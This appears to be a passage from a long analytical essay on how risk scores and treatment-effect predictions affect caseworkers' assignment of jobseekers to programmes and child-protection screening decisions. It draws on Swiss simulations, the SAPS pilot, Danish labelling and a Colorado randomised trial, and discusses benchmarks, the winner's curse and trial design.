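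Zezulka and Genin also claim that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall, but their tables don't support this. The constraints changed who benefited but barely changed the overall rate. With the 2003 places and optimal placement, the rate is 38.6% with or without constraints. With five times the places under highest-risk-first, it is 0.1 points lower with the constraints than without them.

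The result also depends on offices using high scores to decide who gets help. If an office instead used high scores to deny people training, a constraint that lowered women's scores could benefit women.

The gap between Swiss citizens and non-citizens moved much further. The observed rates were 35.7% for citizens and 51.5% for non-citizens, a gap of 15.8 points. Highest-risk-first with optimal placement reduced it to 9.5 points, almost entirely because the non-citizens' rate fell to 44.6%. With five times the places the gap was 4.6 points, with 32.9% of citizens and 37.5% of non-citizens long-term unemployed. (In the published table for the larger programmes, the two column headings are the wrong way round, as its row of observed rates makes clear.)

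These gaps are all in outcomes, but an office may also care about access. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) give the example of an office where women gain more from vocational training and men from computer courses. An assignment that maximises employment would send all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses. Both groups might be equally likely to find work, but no woman could take a computer course. Bearth and colleagues therefore require that a person's chance of being assigned to each programme be unrelated to gender or another protected characteristic. They remove the statistical link between that characteristic and the other data before fitting a short decision tree. On Swiss records, this made access much more equal and reduced average employment only slightly, although some people gained and others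 lost, mostly among those with a weak attachment to the labour market. An office that wants equal access can therefore make it a requirement of the assignments. Correcting the risk scores is a less direct method, and in the simulation by Zezulka and Genin it worked against equal outcomes.

### What the width of the range measures

Both benchmarks assign people in the same order and with the same places available. They differ only in how well each person's programme suits them. The width of the range is therefore the value of choosing the right programme, given that the office follows the priority order. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cem, it is 5.3 points. In Switzerland, under highest-risk-first, it is 1.4 points (about 450 people) with the 2003 places and 3.7 points (about 1,190 people) with five times as many places. The range widens because a good choice is worth more when the best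 courses are not already full.

A risk score changes the order in which people are assigned, and switching from highest-risk-first to middle-group-first moved the overall rate by at most 0.2 points. Choosing programmes well moved it by at least seven times as much, but a risk score doesn't help with that, so the width of the range is not the effect of introducing a score. To get near the optimal benchmark, caseworkers would need to know a lot about which programmes work for whom, or the tool would have to give them estimates of treatment effects.

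The range is probably also too wide because of the winner's curse. Suppose that two courses would both leave Ana with a risk of exactly 50%, but that the estimate for each is equally likely to be 45% or 55%. An analyst who picks the course with the lower estimate will see 45% three times out of four, so on average she will report 47.5%. The apparent gain of 2.5 points is noise. A lottery ignores the estimates when it picks a course, so its average stays at 50%. The winner's curse therefore lowers the optimal benchmark but not the random one, which widens the range between them.

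*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines this problem in the placement of refugees. It describes two cases in which researchers compared predicted employment under an algorithm's placements with the employment actually observed. They reported improvements of 20–40% in one case and 40–75% in the other. Comparing a simulated 38.6% with an observed 41.4% is the same kind of exercise. Comparing 38.6% with 40.0% is a little safer because both numbers come from the same model, but the model's errors still make the first look better than it should.

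Training the model on one half of the records and simulating on the other does not solve this, because the simulation still uses the same estimates both to choose a person's programme and to measure the result. Goller and colleagues tried a partial remedy in a version of their simulation with no limits on programme places. When they sent each person to the programme with the best estimate, average employment was 222 days, 51 more than under random assignment. When they moved people only if the estimated gain was statistically significant, the advantage fell to 37 days. Some of the 14-day difference may be real gains that were too uncertain to pass the test. Zezulka and Genin did not apply such a filter, and they report the 1.4 points without a margin of error.

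## Checking whether caseworkers really fall between the benchmarks

Zezulka and Genin describe their two benchmarks as upper and lower bounds on what might happen when caseworkers see risk scores. The optimal benchmark represents caseworkers who are very good at telling which programme suits whom, and the random one represents caseworkers who can't tell at all. Caseworkers can fall outside these bounds, by doing worse than random assignment or better than the computed optimum.

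### Worse than a lottery

A caseworker can do worse than random assignment, which leaves Ana, Ben and Cem with an average risk of 42.0%. Suppose the caseworker decides that Ana, whose risk is 60%, is beyond help and assigns her no course. Ben has been asking for training, so he gets it. Cem seems lively enough to need only a little encouragement, so he goes to the job-search course. Each choice sounds reasonable, but together they make up the worst of the six possible assignments, with an average risk of 46.7%. Ana misses the course that would have helped her most, and Cem takes the one that harms him.

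For an office with a single course, a short formula shows when this happens:

rate = r̄ + p × τ̄ + Cov(a, τ).

Here r̄ is the average risk without the course, p is the share of people who get a place, and τ̄ is the average effect of the course on a person's risk. The last term is the covariance between getting a place (a is 1 or 0) and the effect τ. It is negative if places go to people the course helps more than average, and positive if they go to people it helps less. In a lottery where everyone has the same chance of a place, the covariance is zero on average.

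In the earlier example with 1,000 jobseekers and 250 places, r̄ is 42%, p is 25% and τ̄ is −7.2 points, so an even lottery gives a rate of 40.2%. Giving all the places to high-risk people makes the covariance −1.95 points and lowers the rate to 38.25%, while giving them all to low-risk people makes the covariance +1.3 points and raises the rate to 41.5%. So random placement is the worst case only if caseworkers do not systematically prefer people whom the course helps less. Caseworkers may well have this preference without noticing, because people with good prospects tend to find work after any course, which makes both the course and the caseworker look successful.

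An analyst can compute the true worst case by reversing the optimisation to find the assignment with the highest total risk for the same places.

### Better than the computed optimum

The optimal plan sends Ana to training because her predicted risk there is 40%. Suppose she can't attend because the course meets in the mornings, when she takes her father to dialysis. Her caseworker knows this, but it isn't in the data. Her true risk with a training place is then 60%, the same as without one. If the office carries out the plan anyway, the three risks are 60%, 40% and 30%. Their average is 43.3%, which is above the random benchmark of 42.0%.

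The caseworker can do better by giving the training place to Cem, keeping Ben in job search and leaving Ana without a programme, which makes the average 40.0%. To do this, he has to set aside the priority order. If he served Ana first and gave her the best option still open to her, she would take the job-search place for a gain of 2 points, Ben would get the training place, and the average would be 44.3%.

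His 40.0% is still worse than the computed optimum of 36.7%. But the model's figure for Ana is an average over people with her record. Suppose half of them can't attend training and have a risk of 60% with a place, while the other half can attend and have a risk of 20%. The plan leads to 43.3% in an office where Ana can't attend and 30.0% in one where she can, which averages 36.7%, as the analyst calculated. A caseworker who knows whether Ana can attend gets 40.0% and 30.0%, an average of 35.0%. He beats the optimal benchmark even though the model's estimates are correct on average, because that benchmark is only the best result possible using the records alone.

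Estimation error, by contrast, inflates the computed optimum (the winner's curse), which loosens the bound but doesn't let caseworkers exceed it. In *Priority to unemployed immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) simulated assignment to training programmes in Flanders, where people worked 16.1 of the following 30 months on average. Giving everyone their best option, with no limit on places, raised this to 19.4 months. Moving people only for statistically significant gains raised it to 18.8. Up to 0.6 months of the apparent 3.3-month gain may therefore be noise.

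### When the range holds

Even if the estimates are right, the range from optimal to random contains the caseworkers' result only under certain conditions:

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers have no useful private information about who benefits | They can beat the optimal benchmark |
| They serve people in the assumed priority order | They can land on either side of the range |
| They have the same options and places as in the calculation | They can land on either side of the range |
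| Within the priority order, they match people to programmes at least as well as a lottery does | They can do worse than the random benchmark |

The second condition is the most problematic for a decision-support tool. Both Swiss benchmarks depend on it, but caseworkers are free to ignore the score, and some will help whoever comes in first or whoever asks. Departing from the score's order isn't necessarily bad. In the version of the example where training hardly helps Ana, following the order led to an average risk of 42.3%, and a caseworker who gave her place to Cem would lower it to 40.0% without any private information.

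An analyst who doubts that caseworkers will follow the order, or that they match people better than chance, can use the wider range from the worst to the best of all possible assignments. For Ana, Ben and Cem, it runs from 36.7% to 46.7%, almost twice the width of the original range. The wider range is more likely to contain the actual result but is less useful, since an office would learn only that the tool might do a lot of good or a lot of harm.

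Even this range depends on the first condition. With the Ana who can't attend, the worst assignment leads to 48.3%, which the analyst can't know from her data. She would have to assume how much caseworkers know that she doesn't.

### Why the Swiss rate lies above the range

The observed Swiss rate of 41.4% is higher than both random benchmarks, which are 40.0% and 40.2% with the 2003 places. This doesn't strictly contradict the claim about bounds, because the range is meant for caseworkers who see risk scores, and the caseworkers of 2003 did not. But it would be odd if showing caseworkers a score guaranteed an improvement of at least 1.2 points however badly they used it. Zezulka and Genin list the 41.4% as the status quo and do not explain why it is so high, so any explanation is conjecture.

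The 41.4% may not be comparable with the benchmarks, because it is the observed rate, while the benchmarks are averages of a model's estimates. If those estimates are about a point too low on average, the whole range is too low. A simple test is to apply the same estimates to the assignments caseworkers actually made. If the result is 41.4%, the model's estimates do not explain the discrepancy. Researchers could run this test, since Zezulka and Genin have published their code and the data can be obtained for research.

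Another possibility is that the simulated lottery gives places to different people than the caseworkers did. Under highest-risk-first, it gives the small, effective courses to people near the top of the list, whereas the caseworkers of 2003 often gave them to people with better prospects. Only 20% of those on computer courses were non-citizens, compared with 36% of all jobseekers, and people in vocational training had earned about 49,300 francs a year, compared with 43,500 for the whole group. The lottery's advantage over the observed outcomes also comes entirely from non-citizens, whose rate is 47.3% under the lottery, compared with the observed 51.5%. The citizens' rate is slightly higher under the lottery than observed.

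This second explanation probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The gap of 1.4 points is about 450 people, and the six programmes had 8,363 places, so each hundred places would have to prevent about five more cases of long-term unemployment than they did under the caseworkers. That is a lot, given that 70% of the places were in job search, which changed the average person's risk by only 3.4 points. Middle-group-first also gives the best courses to different people, but its lottery leads to almost the same rate for non-citizens, 47.6%. The model's estimates therefore seem likely to account for part of the gap.

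A rough calculation also supports this. Among people who had no programme, 41% became long-term unemployed. If everybody would have had that rate without a programme, the programmes' average effects imply that an even lottery for the same places would lead to about 41.2%, very close to what the caseworkers achieved. The lottery figure is above 41% because the harm from the many job-search places slightly outweighs the good from the small courses.

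### What caseworkers achieve without scores

Several other studies have compared caseworkers' choices with random allocation, and most found little difference. The question goes back to *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2003), which examined how Swiss caseworkers distributed people among programmes in 1998. It used unemployment and social security records to compare participants in each programme with similar people in the others. According to the published version, the caseworkers' choices led to roughly the same employment rate after the programmes as random allocation would have, while statistical rules did substantially better, even when places were limited.

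Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter (2017), in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes*, looked at who went on job-search programmes in Switzerland in 2003. Cockx and colleagues studied short vocational courses, longer vocational courses and courses that help people choose an occupation, using data on about 60,000 people in Flanders who lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Goller and colleagues also compared the lottery with the caseworkers' own choices in the German simulation described earlier. All three studies kept the number of places fixed and gave everybody the same chance in the lottery, unlike the Swiss simulation that used a priority order.

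| Study | Outcome | Caseworkers | By lot | Best assignment tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knaus and colleagues | Effect on participants' employment in the first six months, in months | −0.82 | −0.78 | −0.33 |
| Cockx and colleagues | Months in work out of 30 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.4 |
| Goller and colleagues | Days in regular work over three years | 171.3 | 171.3 | 178.2 |

The two methods could hardly have produced very different averages in Flanders or Germany, because 94% and 84% of people, respectively, got no programme under either method. The results for people whose assignment changed are more informative. In Flanders, people moved to a different option by the lottery worked 0.9% more than under the caseworkers' assignments, and people moved by the best assignment worked 19% more. In Germany, the lottery made no difference to the people it moved.

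Knaus and colleagues also computed the worst case, in which the 12,712 people whom the programme harmed most take the places and lose 1.07 months of work each. (The paper's text gives the difference between the best and worst cases as about 0.65 months, but its table implies 0.74.) The caseworkers' result is about a third of the way from the worst assignment to the best. It is about one day worse than the lottery's, a difference that could easily be chance.

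The programme harmed almost everyone in the short run, because people look for work less while they are on a course. The harm is greatest for those who would otherwise have found a job quickly. Yet caseworkers sent 16% of the people whom the programme harmed and only 7% of those whom it helped. It helped only 674 of more than 78,000 people, but among everyone with at least a 10% chance of being sent, those who stood to lose more were also generally more likely to go.

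These studies are less independent than they look. Michael Lechner is an author of all four, and the Flemish and German ones use a method he developed, so a flaw in the approach could affect several results. Knaus and colleagues cite some support from other studies, Bell and Orr's on the United States and Frölich's on Sweden, which both reject the idea that caseworkers allocate training efficiently.

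### Skill that the records hide

All of these comparisons assume unconfoundedness. A caseworker who uses private information well violates that assumption, and the comparison can then miss his skill completely.

Suppose a hundred people have Ana's record, each with a 60% risk of long-term unemployment without training. Training would cut the risk to 20% for the half who can attend and would do nothing for the other half. The office has 25 places, and the caseworker gives them to people he knows can attend. Five of these 25 become long-term unemployed, as do 45 of the remaining 75, so the overall rate is 50%.

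The caseworker's knowledge of who could attend training saved five people from long-term unemployment. The rate was 50%, but a lottery would have given half the places to people who couldn't attend, and the rate would have been 55%. An analyst sees a rate of 20% with training and 60% without it, and assumes that training would cut anyone's risk by 40 points. She calculates that a lottery would also have led to 50%, so she concludes that the caseworker added nothing and credits all the value of his knowledge to the course.

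Goller and colleagues used a placebo test to look for hidden differences. They checked whether people who would enter a programme in 2010 were already working more two years earlier than similar people who wouldn't. The programme can't have caused such a difference, so finding one would show that the records were missing something. For the three programmes they studied, the difference from people without a programme was at most 2.3 days over a year and not statistically significant. For a fourth, training inside a firm, it was 14.9 days for men and 9.0 for women. They dropped this programme, reasoning that the firm also influences who takes part and may know things the records don't contain. Cockx and colleagues dropped intensive counselling because their placebo tests suggested a similar problem.

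Dropping these programmes is sensible, but the comparisons then leave out the cases where private information most visibly affected the selection. The placebo test also can't detect the kind of knowledge in the example. Without training, the people who can attend and those who can't have the same risk, so they would look the same two years earlier. The studies therefore show only that caseworkers are about as good as a lottery at using the facts in the records to pick the people who benefit. How much they gain from what they learn in conversation remains unknown.

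### Exceptions that beat chance

The evidence most favourable to discretion comes from a different service. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied how caseworkers in St. Louis placed homeless households between 2007 and 2014, when the city had no formula for setting priorities. They concentrated on emergency shelter, the basic service, and transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally better at keeping households from returning to homeless services.

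They first tried to predict the placements with very short decision trees, which ask at most four questions in a row. One tree predicted transitional housing for households headed by a man with a monthly income of at most about $667 if he had called the city's hotline before or was under 23. The AUC, the standard measure of such predictions, is the probability that the model ranks a household that got the service above one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The short trees had AUCs of 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing.

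Pokharel and colleagues then defined discretion as any decision that the short tree predicted incorrectly. Caseworkers mostly used discretion for less vulnerable households. They were good at choosing which households to move up from the predicted shelter place to transitional housing, since the estimated benefit to those households was significantly higher than to households picked at random. There is no sign that they were equally good at choosing which households to move down, since those households did not lose significantly less than randomly picked ones would have.

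This is encouraging, but it concerns only the exceptions. A caseworker could make excellent exceptions to a poor rule and still do no better than a lottery overall. Calling these decisions discretion is also a guess about caseworkers' reasoning, since a decision that doesn't fit a four-question tree may follow a more complicated rule. A larger model using the same 34 recorded features scored 0.95 and 0.94, so most of the exceptions were probably based on facts in the records, or on things closely related to them, rather than on private information.

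*Budgeting Discretion* (2026), a newer study of homelessness services, uses the same kind of definition but treats the use of transitional housing as a trade-off over time. This matters for comparisons with an optimal benchmark, which is calculated by assigning everyone at once with full information about who will arrive. By that standard, a caseworker who holds back a place today because a needier household may arrive next week can look wasteful.

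### Lack of skill, other goals or quotas

Lechner and Smith offered three explanations for their result. Caseworkers may want to maximise employment but lack the skill or knowledge to do it. They may have another goal, such as giving the most expensive services to the people who are worst off. Or the federal authorities may have distorted local decisions by setting minimum numbers of participants for each programme and region.

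The task is probably very hard. A caseworker sees what happens to each person under only one assignment, so he never finds out whether another would have worked better. Even researchers with the records of 300,000 people struggle to estimate these effects. In the German study, the typical uncertainty in one person's estimated effect was 16 to 25 days of work, about as large as the variation in effects between people, which was 15 to 27 days. A caseworker with a few hundred clients has little chance of learning from experience who gains the most from which course.

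*How Do Caseworkers Affect Job Search Outcomes?* (Ziegler 2025) found real differences in caseworkers' overall performance. It compared caseworkers in offices of the Austrian employment service that assign jobseekers by month of birth, which keeps the best caseworkers from being given the easiest clients. But overall performance includes everything a caseworker does for a client, such as giving advice and passing on vacancies, so it doesn't show how well he chooses programmes.

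The best-documented explanation for Flanders is that caseworkers had a different goal. The employment service judged them by job placement rates, with targets such as 70% of participants in work within six months of finishing a course. Suppose one jobseeker has a 75% chance of finding work without the course and 80% with it, and another has a 30% chance without it and 60% with it. The second gains six times as much, but the first is more likely to help the caseworker meet the target. Cockx and colleagues, one of whom (Joost Bollens) worked at the agency, point out that a lottery-like result would be expected when an agency sets targets for placements rather than for effects.

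The goal Lechner and Smith suggested, helping the worst off, fits the later evidence less well. In Germany, men who took part in a programme had worked 293 days in the previous five years, compared with 224 for those who did not, so caseworkers were not favouring people with the worst records. People with the worst records also tended to benefit more, so a caseworker who put them first would probably have done a little better than a lottery, even without knowing anything about treatment effects.

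The Swiss job-search programmes show how hard it is to tell whether caseworkers lacked knowledge or had a different goal. Caseworkers had rated each jobseeker's employability, and 43% of the people whom the programme helped had a low rating, compared with 14% of the rest. Using only these ratings to fill the places mainly with low-rated people would have cut the average loss from 0.82 to 0.61 months of work. The caseworkers evidently knew who would struggle to find work. They may not have realised that these people had the least to lose from a course, or they may have preferred to send people who seemed more likely to succeed.

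Quotas can explain why so many people took programmes that did them no good. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* reports that over half of all unemployed people in Switzerland enrol in some programme. It also finds that, among those unemployed in 2014 and 2015, basic courses such as job application training still lowered employment and earnings in the third year after they began. But quotas are a weaker explanation for why caseworkers did no better than chance, because the simulated lotteries had to fill the same number of places. Quotas could explain that result only if they limited caseworkers' choices locally, for instance where a region had to fill a job-search course but had few people who suited it. Knaus and colleagues did not account for regional limits, so part of the gain from their best assignment may have been unachievable.

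An office needs to know which explanation applies before it can guess where in the range a new tool will leave it. Caseworkers who want to choose well but lack the knowledge could move towards the optimum if the tool gave them estimates of treatment effects. Caseworkers who have to meet a placement target might use a risk score to find the people who will get a job anyway, which could leave the office with more long-term unemployment than a lottery would.

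## Testing the advice in a field experiment

An office that can't predict how its caseworkers will use a score can run an experiment. It shows them the score in randomly chosen cases, withholds it in the rest, and compares outcomes for the two groups. Because the cases are chosen at random, caseworkers' skill, private information and placement targets should be about the same in both groups. The comparison doesn't depend on the assumptions about old records, and it reflects how caseworkers actually respond to the score.

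### Offering, opening and following

The office learns the effect of offering the advice, known as the intent-to-treat effect. This is an average across caseworkers who never open the advice, those who read it but don't follow it, and those who act on it. It is the right number for deciding whether to introduce the tool, provided caseworkers use it as much after the trial as during it.

If advice that nobody opens has no effect, then

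effect of offering = share of cases in which caseworkers open the advice × average effect of opening it.

Suppose long-term unemployment is 38% in the group whose caseworkers are offered advice and 40% in the group without it, and caseworkers in the first group open the advice for 40% of jobseekers. Offering the advice lowers the rate by 2 points, and opening it lowers the rate by an average of 5 points among jobseekers whose caseworkers chose to open it. The effect could be different if the office made caseworkers open the advice for everyone.

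The effect of following the advice is harder to estimate. A caseworker who follows the advice might have made the same decision without it. The advice may also change his decision without his following it, for instance if Nadia's high score leads him to ask more questions and he finds out about the supplier. The share of decisions that match the advice is informative only if the computer also produces advice for the other group, without showing it to anyone.

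### Cases, caseworkers or offices

Randomising individual cases gives the largest number of independent units, but each caseworker then works both with and without the tool. After seeing fifty scores, a caseworker may work out that long gaps in employment raise them, and apply this to clients whose scores he can't see. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a Swiss pilot that avoided this design partly for that reason, and partly because caseworkers might not bother with a tool that covered only some of their clients. The pilot had 21 employment offices, too few to randomise whole offices, so the researchers randomised caseworkers within each office.

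Of the 35,390 jobseekers, 2,263 moved to a caseworker outside their original group, so the researchers counted each jobseeker under their first caseworker. Managers could also have steered difficult newcomers towards one group, so the researchers analysed people already registered separately from later arrivals. The two groups had similar characteristics everywhere except in Geneva, where someone seems to have reallocated caseworkers after the draw.

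Limited capacity is a problem for any experiment inside one office. Suppose a course has twelve places, and the caseworkers with advice and those without normally fill six each. If the advised caseworkers learn how good the course is and take all twelve, their clients gain six places and the other clients lose six. The trial will show a difference of twelve places, although the office as a whole may have gained nothing. Randomising whole offices rather than caseworkers avoids this when each office has its own places.

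In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) looked for a similar problem in a Colorado trial of risk scores in child protection. They tested whether children without a score did worse on days when many other families had one. They found no sign of this, but their margins of error were large.

### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome such as long-term unemployment, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

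15.7 × p(1 − p) / d² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here p is the usual rate and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. The last bracket is needed when caseworkers are randomised. It contains m, the number of clients per caseworker, and ρ, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between caseworkers.

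In Zezulka and Genin's simulation, random and optimal placement differed by 1.4 percentage points. A trial that randomised individual jobseekers would need about 19,200 people in each group to detect a difference that large if the usual rate is about 40%. Rasmussen (2021), in *Empirical Essays on the Effectiveness of Active Labor Market Policies*, estimates that caseworkers account for about 6% of the variation in the length of unemployment within a Danish jobcentre and year. If the same share applied here and each caseworker had 163 clients, the median in the Swiss pilot, a trial that randomised caseworkers would need about 206,000 people in each group.

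This is a rough estimate, and researchers can reduce the number considerably by adjusting for each caseworker's results before the trial. But the number rises if caseworkers seldom use the advice. If they open it for only 37% of people, a 1.4-point effect of opening it becomes an average effect of 0.5 points, and the trial has to be about seven times as large.

### Effects that change with use

A caseworker may treat the hundredth score differently from the first. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that allow for this. Suppose an office compares four groups of caseworkers on the same day, six months into a trial:

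| Caseworkers' experience with the tool | Long-term unemployment among that day's clients |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 40% |
| Have it today for the first time | 37% |
| Have had it for six months | 39% |
| Had it for six months and lost it today | 42% |

The global effect, which compares caseworkers who have always had the tool with those who never had it, is −1 point here. It is the sum of an immediate effect of −3 points when caseworkers first see the tool and a habituation effect of +2 points from having used it for months. The skilling effect, which compares caseworkers who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, is +2 points here, so the caseworkers who lost the tool have become worse at working without it.

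The immediate effect suggests that the advice is good but caseworkers have stopped paying attention to it, which the office might be able to fix. An office that knew only the global effect might scrap the tool as nearly useless.

Randomising cases can give a badly wrong answer under these conditions. If using the tool in half their cases changed caseworkers as much as using it in all of them, the trial would compare 39% with 42% and show a 3-point benefit, three times the true one. The control cases would have worse results because the caseworkers handling them had come to depend on the tool.

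Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design, in which some caseworkers always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. The office can then make all four comparisons at any date. This design is less precise than a simple split between always and never having the tool, which can estimate the global effect with fewer people. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

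Their framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that advice affects people only through the decisions made about them. The second assumption would not hold if caseworkers showed jobseekers the algorithm's predictions about them, because a jobseeker might then search harder whatever the caseworker decided.

### The Swiss pilot

The Swiss tool, SAPS (Statistically Assisted Programme Selection), went beyond a risk score and predicted how many months of stable employment a jobseeker would have over the next year if they started each type of programme now. In one example, the predictions were 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 with a computer course and 2.7 with a job-search or personality course. SAPS marked the statistically best options in green, here "no programme" and the computer course, and the worst in red. If caseworkers place people no better than a lottery because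 they don't know what works for whom, these predictions provide the information they lack.

The pilot began in May or June 2005, depending on the office, and ran until December. Caseworkers with access got a one-hour introduction and kept full discretion. They opened the predictions for 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 of the 142 active caseworkers with access never opened any. Behncke and colleagues had excluded caseworkers who refused in advance to take part, so use might have been even lower in an ordinary launch.

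Outside Geneva, where caseworkers almost completely ignored the tool, the choices over the following 90 days were:

| | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the option with the highest prediction | 12% | 12% |
| Chose one of the statistically best options | 29% | 29% |

Caseworkers chose the recommended option in 29% of cases, whether or not they could see the recommendation. Without a control group, the agency might have reported that they followed the advice in 29% of cases.

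The researchers also used the random assignment to estimate the effect of opening a prediction, which avoided comparing keen caseworkers with reluctant ones. Among people already registered, the estimated effect was zero for both measures. A few regional results stood out. In Zürich, opening the predictions raised agreement by 10 points among already registered people who went on a programme, while in Basel one estimate for newcomers was 15 points lower. With this many tests, a few such results are likely to occur by chance.

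Behncke and colleagues found no clear or significant effect on employment, but they report this in one sentence without figures. They conclude that caseworkers either ignored the system or trusted their own experience too much, and suggest paying a bonus for following the advice during a pilot. A bonus would help show whether the advice is any good, but the pilot would no longer test the effect of simply offering it.

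Caseworkers may also have had a good reason to ignore SAPS, because its recommendations did not consider how many programme places were available. In St. Gallen, it ranked further training first for about 480 of the 1,578 jobseekers whose caseworkers had access. Only about five of them got further training as their first programme. In Bern, it ranked "no programme" first for 10% of jobseekers, while 65% went without one. Caseworkers could not have followed such advice for everyone unless the cantons had bought many more places. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because agreement was still almost the same in both groups, at 75% and 74%, when the researchers counted "no programme" as an acceptable choice for everybody.

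The Swiss pilot also couldn't show how good the recommendations were, because caseworkers' indifference to them left assignments unchanged. Behncke and colleagues describe a Michigan pilot that compared statistical targeting with random referral of welfare recipients to employment services. An evaluation suggested that targeting improved employment cost-effectively. Better assignments may therefore have been possible in Switzerland too.

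### A cut-off in Denmark

Danish jobcentres tell both new jobseekers and their caseworkers whether an algorithm classes the jobseeker as at high risk of staying unemployed for more than six months. Rasmussen, Nikolaj Harmon and Robert Mahlstedt used age cut-offs in the algorithm to study the label's effect. Two people of almost the same age can get different labels if they fall on either side of a cut-off, so a sudden jump in outcomes there might be due to the label.

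People just inside the high-risk group were 5–14% less likely to be unemployed after six months than people just outside it. The difference had disappeared after twelve months. But standard checks suggested that people on the two sides of the cut-off may not have been comparable, and Rasmussen draws no firm conclusion. Even a reliable result would have shown the effect of being labelled high-risk rather than the effect of the tool as a whole, and it couldn't have separated the caseworker's response to the label from the jobseeker's.

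### The Colorado trial

The trial by Grimon and Mills took place in one of Colorado's largest counties. On weekday mornings, teams of about five caseworkers review new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They usually have only minutes for each report, and they select about 30% of the reports for investigation.

The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal to foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a risk below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The model relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and didn't use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Caseworkers knew this, and their training included examples in which the score alone would have misled them.

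From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomised households, and each household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The sample had 4,681 children. Judging by their notes, caseworkers consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

The agency's own records are a poor measure of success, because whether it confirms maltreatment depends on whether it investigates. Grimon and Mills therefore used statewide hospital records. They started counting 30 days after the first report to exclude medical care prompted by the investigation itself.

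| Hospital visits per child | Without the tool | Change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |

All six estimates are in the same direction, but none is significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for injuries runs from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. Grimon and Mills combined the six outcomes into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower with access to the tool (p = 0.046). For cases in which caseworkers used the tool, they estimate a reduction of 0.07 standard deviations. They had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index. Most other ways of combining the outcomes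 give similar results, though the result for a simple count of visits is borderline (p = 0.100).

The clearest difference is among the worst-off children. Access reduced the share of children in the top 1% of the harm index by 60% (p = 0.004), or about twenty children, though this test was also not preregistered. Harm in this group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average, so if those twenty averaged about six standard deviations, they could account for the whole drop in the index. The result is still important because these are the children the agency most needs to find, but a handful of them could have changed it.

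The trial found no detectable effect on new reports to the agency or on removals to foster care. The removals result is weak evidence of no effect, because the trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting even a 15% change. The lack of a clear fall in new reports is harder to explain. Grimon and Mills suggest that new reports are a noisy measure and note that reports from the police, which they consider more reliable, fell by 12.5%, but that fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

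### How a score could help without being followed

Access to the tool didn't change the overall investigation rate, and caseworkers with access didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Grimon and Mills argue that these caseworkers made better choices about which children to investigate among those with similar scores.

The main evidence comes from the children whom caseworkers decided not to investigate. Random assignment makes the groups with and without the tool equally at risk to begin with, so if uninvestigated children later come to less harm in one group, caseworkers in that group were probably better at recognising who was safe. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Caseworkers with the tool also found injuries on 11% of the children they investigated, compared with 6% without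 it.

The notes from team meetings suggest how this happened. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and the increase was about the same for words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Grimon and Mills think that the score saved caseworkers from piecing together the family's history, so they could consider what had changed. In line with this, almost all the benefit was in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But Grimon and Mills chose the word lists themselves, and they can't rule out that the tool worked simply as a reminder to think about the family's past.

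This explanation requires investigations to be very effective. If the tool led caseworkers to investigate one child in twenty whom they would otherwise have left alone, and to leave alone the same number whom they would otherwise have investigated, each new investigation would have to prevent one standard deviation more harm than the one it replaced. If it was one child in ten, each would have to prevent half a standard deviation more, about the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who didn't. Repeated reports gave the tool more than one chance to affect a child, which makes the effect more plausible, but it is still large.

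### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the agency used the score alone to decide whether to investigate, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

They used the children whose caseworkers had no access to the tool. Where the caseworkers' decision matched the rule, the observed outcome stands. If caseworkers investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, the calculation assumes that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. If the rule would have investigated a child whom caseworkers left alone, the estimated harm is

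max(y − R, H),

where y is the observed harm, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation and H is the lowest possible value of the index.

Suppose caseworkers did not investigate a child with a score of 19 and a harm index of 0.8, but did investigate a child with a score of 4 and a harm index of 0.1. If R is 0.5, the method assumes that the rule lowers the first child's harm to 0.3 and leaves the second child's at 0.1, so their average falls from 0.45 to 0.2. But if the investigation had also lowered the second child's harm by 0.5, cancelling it would raise that child's harm to 0.6, and the average would still be 0.45. The method leaves out this possible increase, so it gives a best case for the algorithm.

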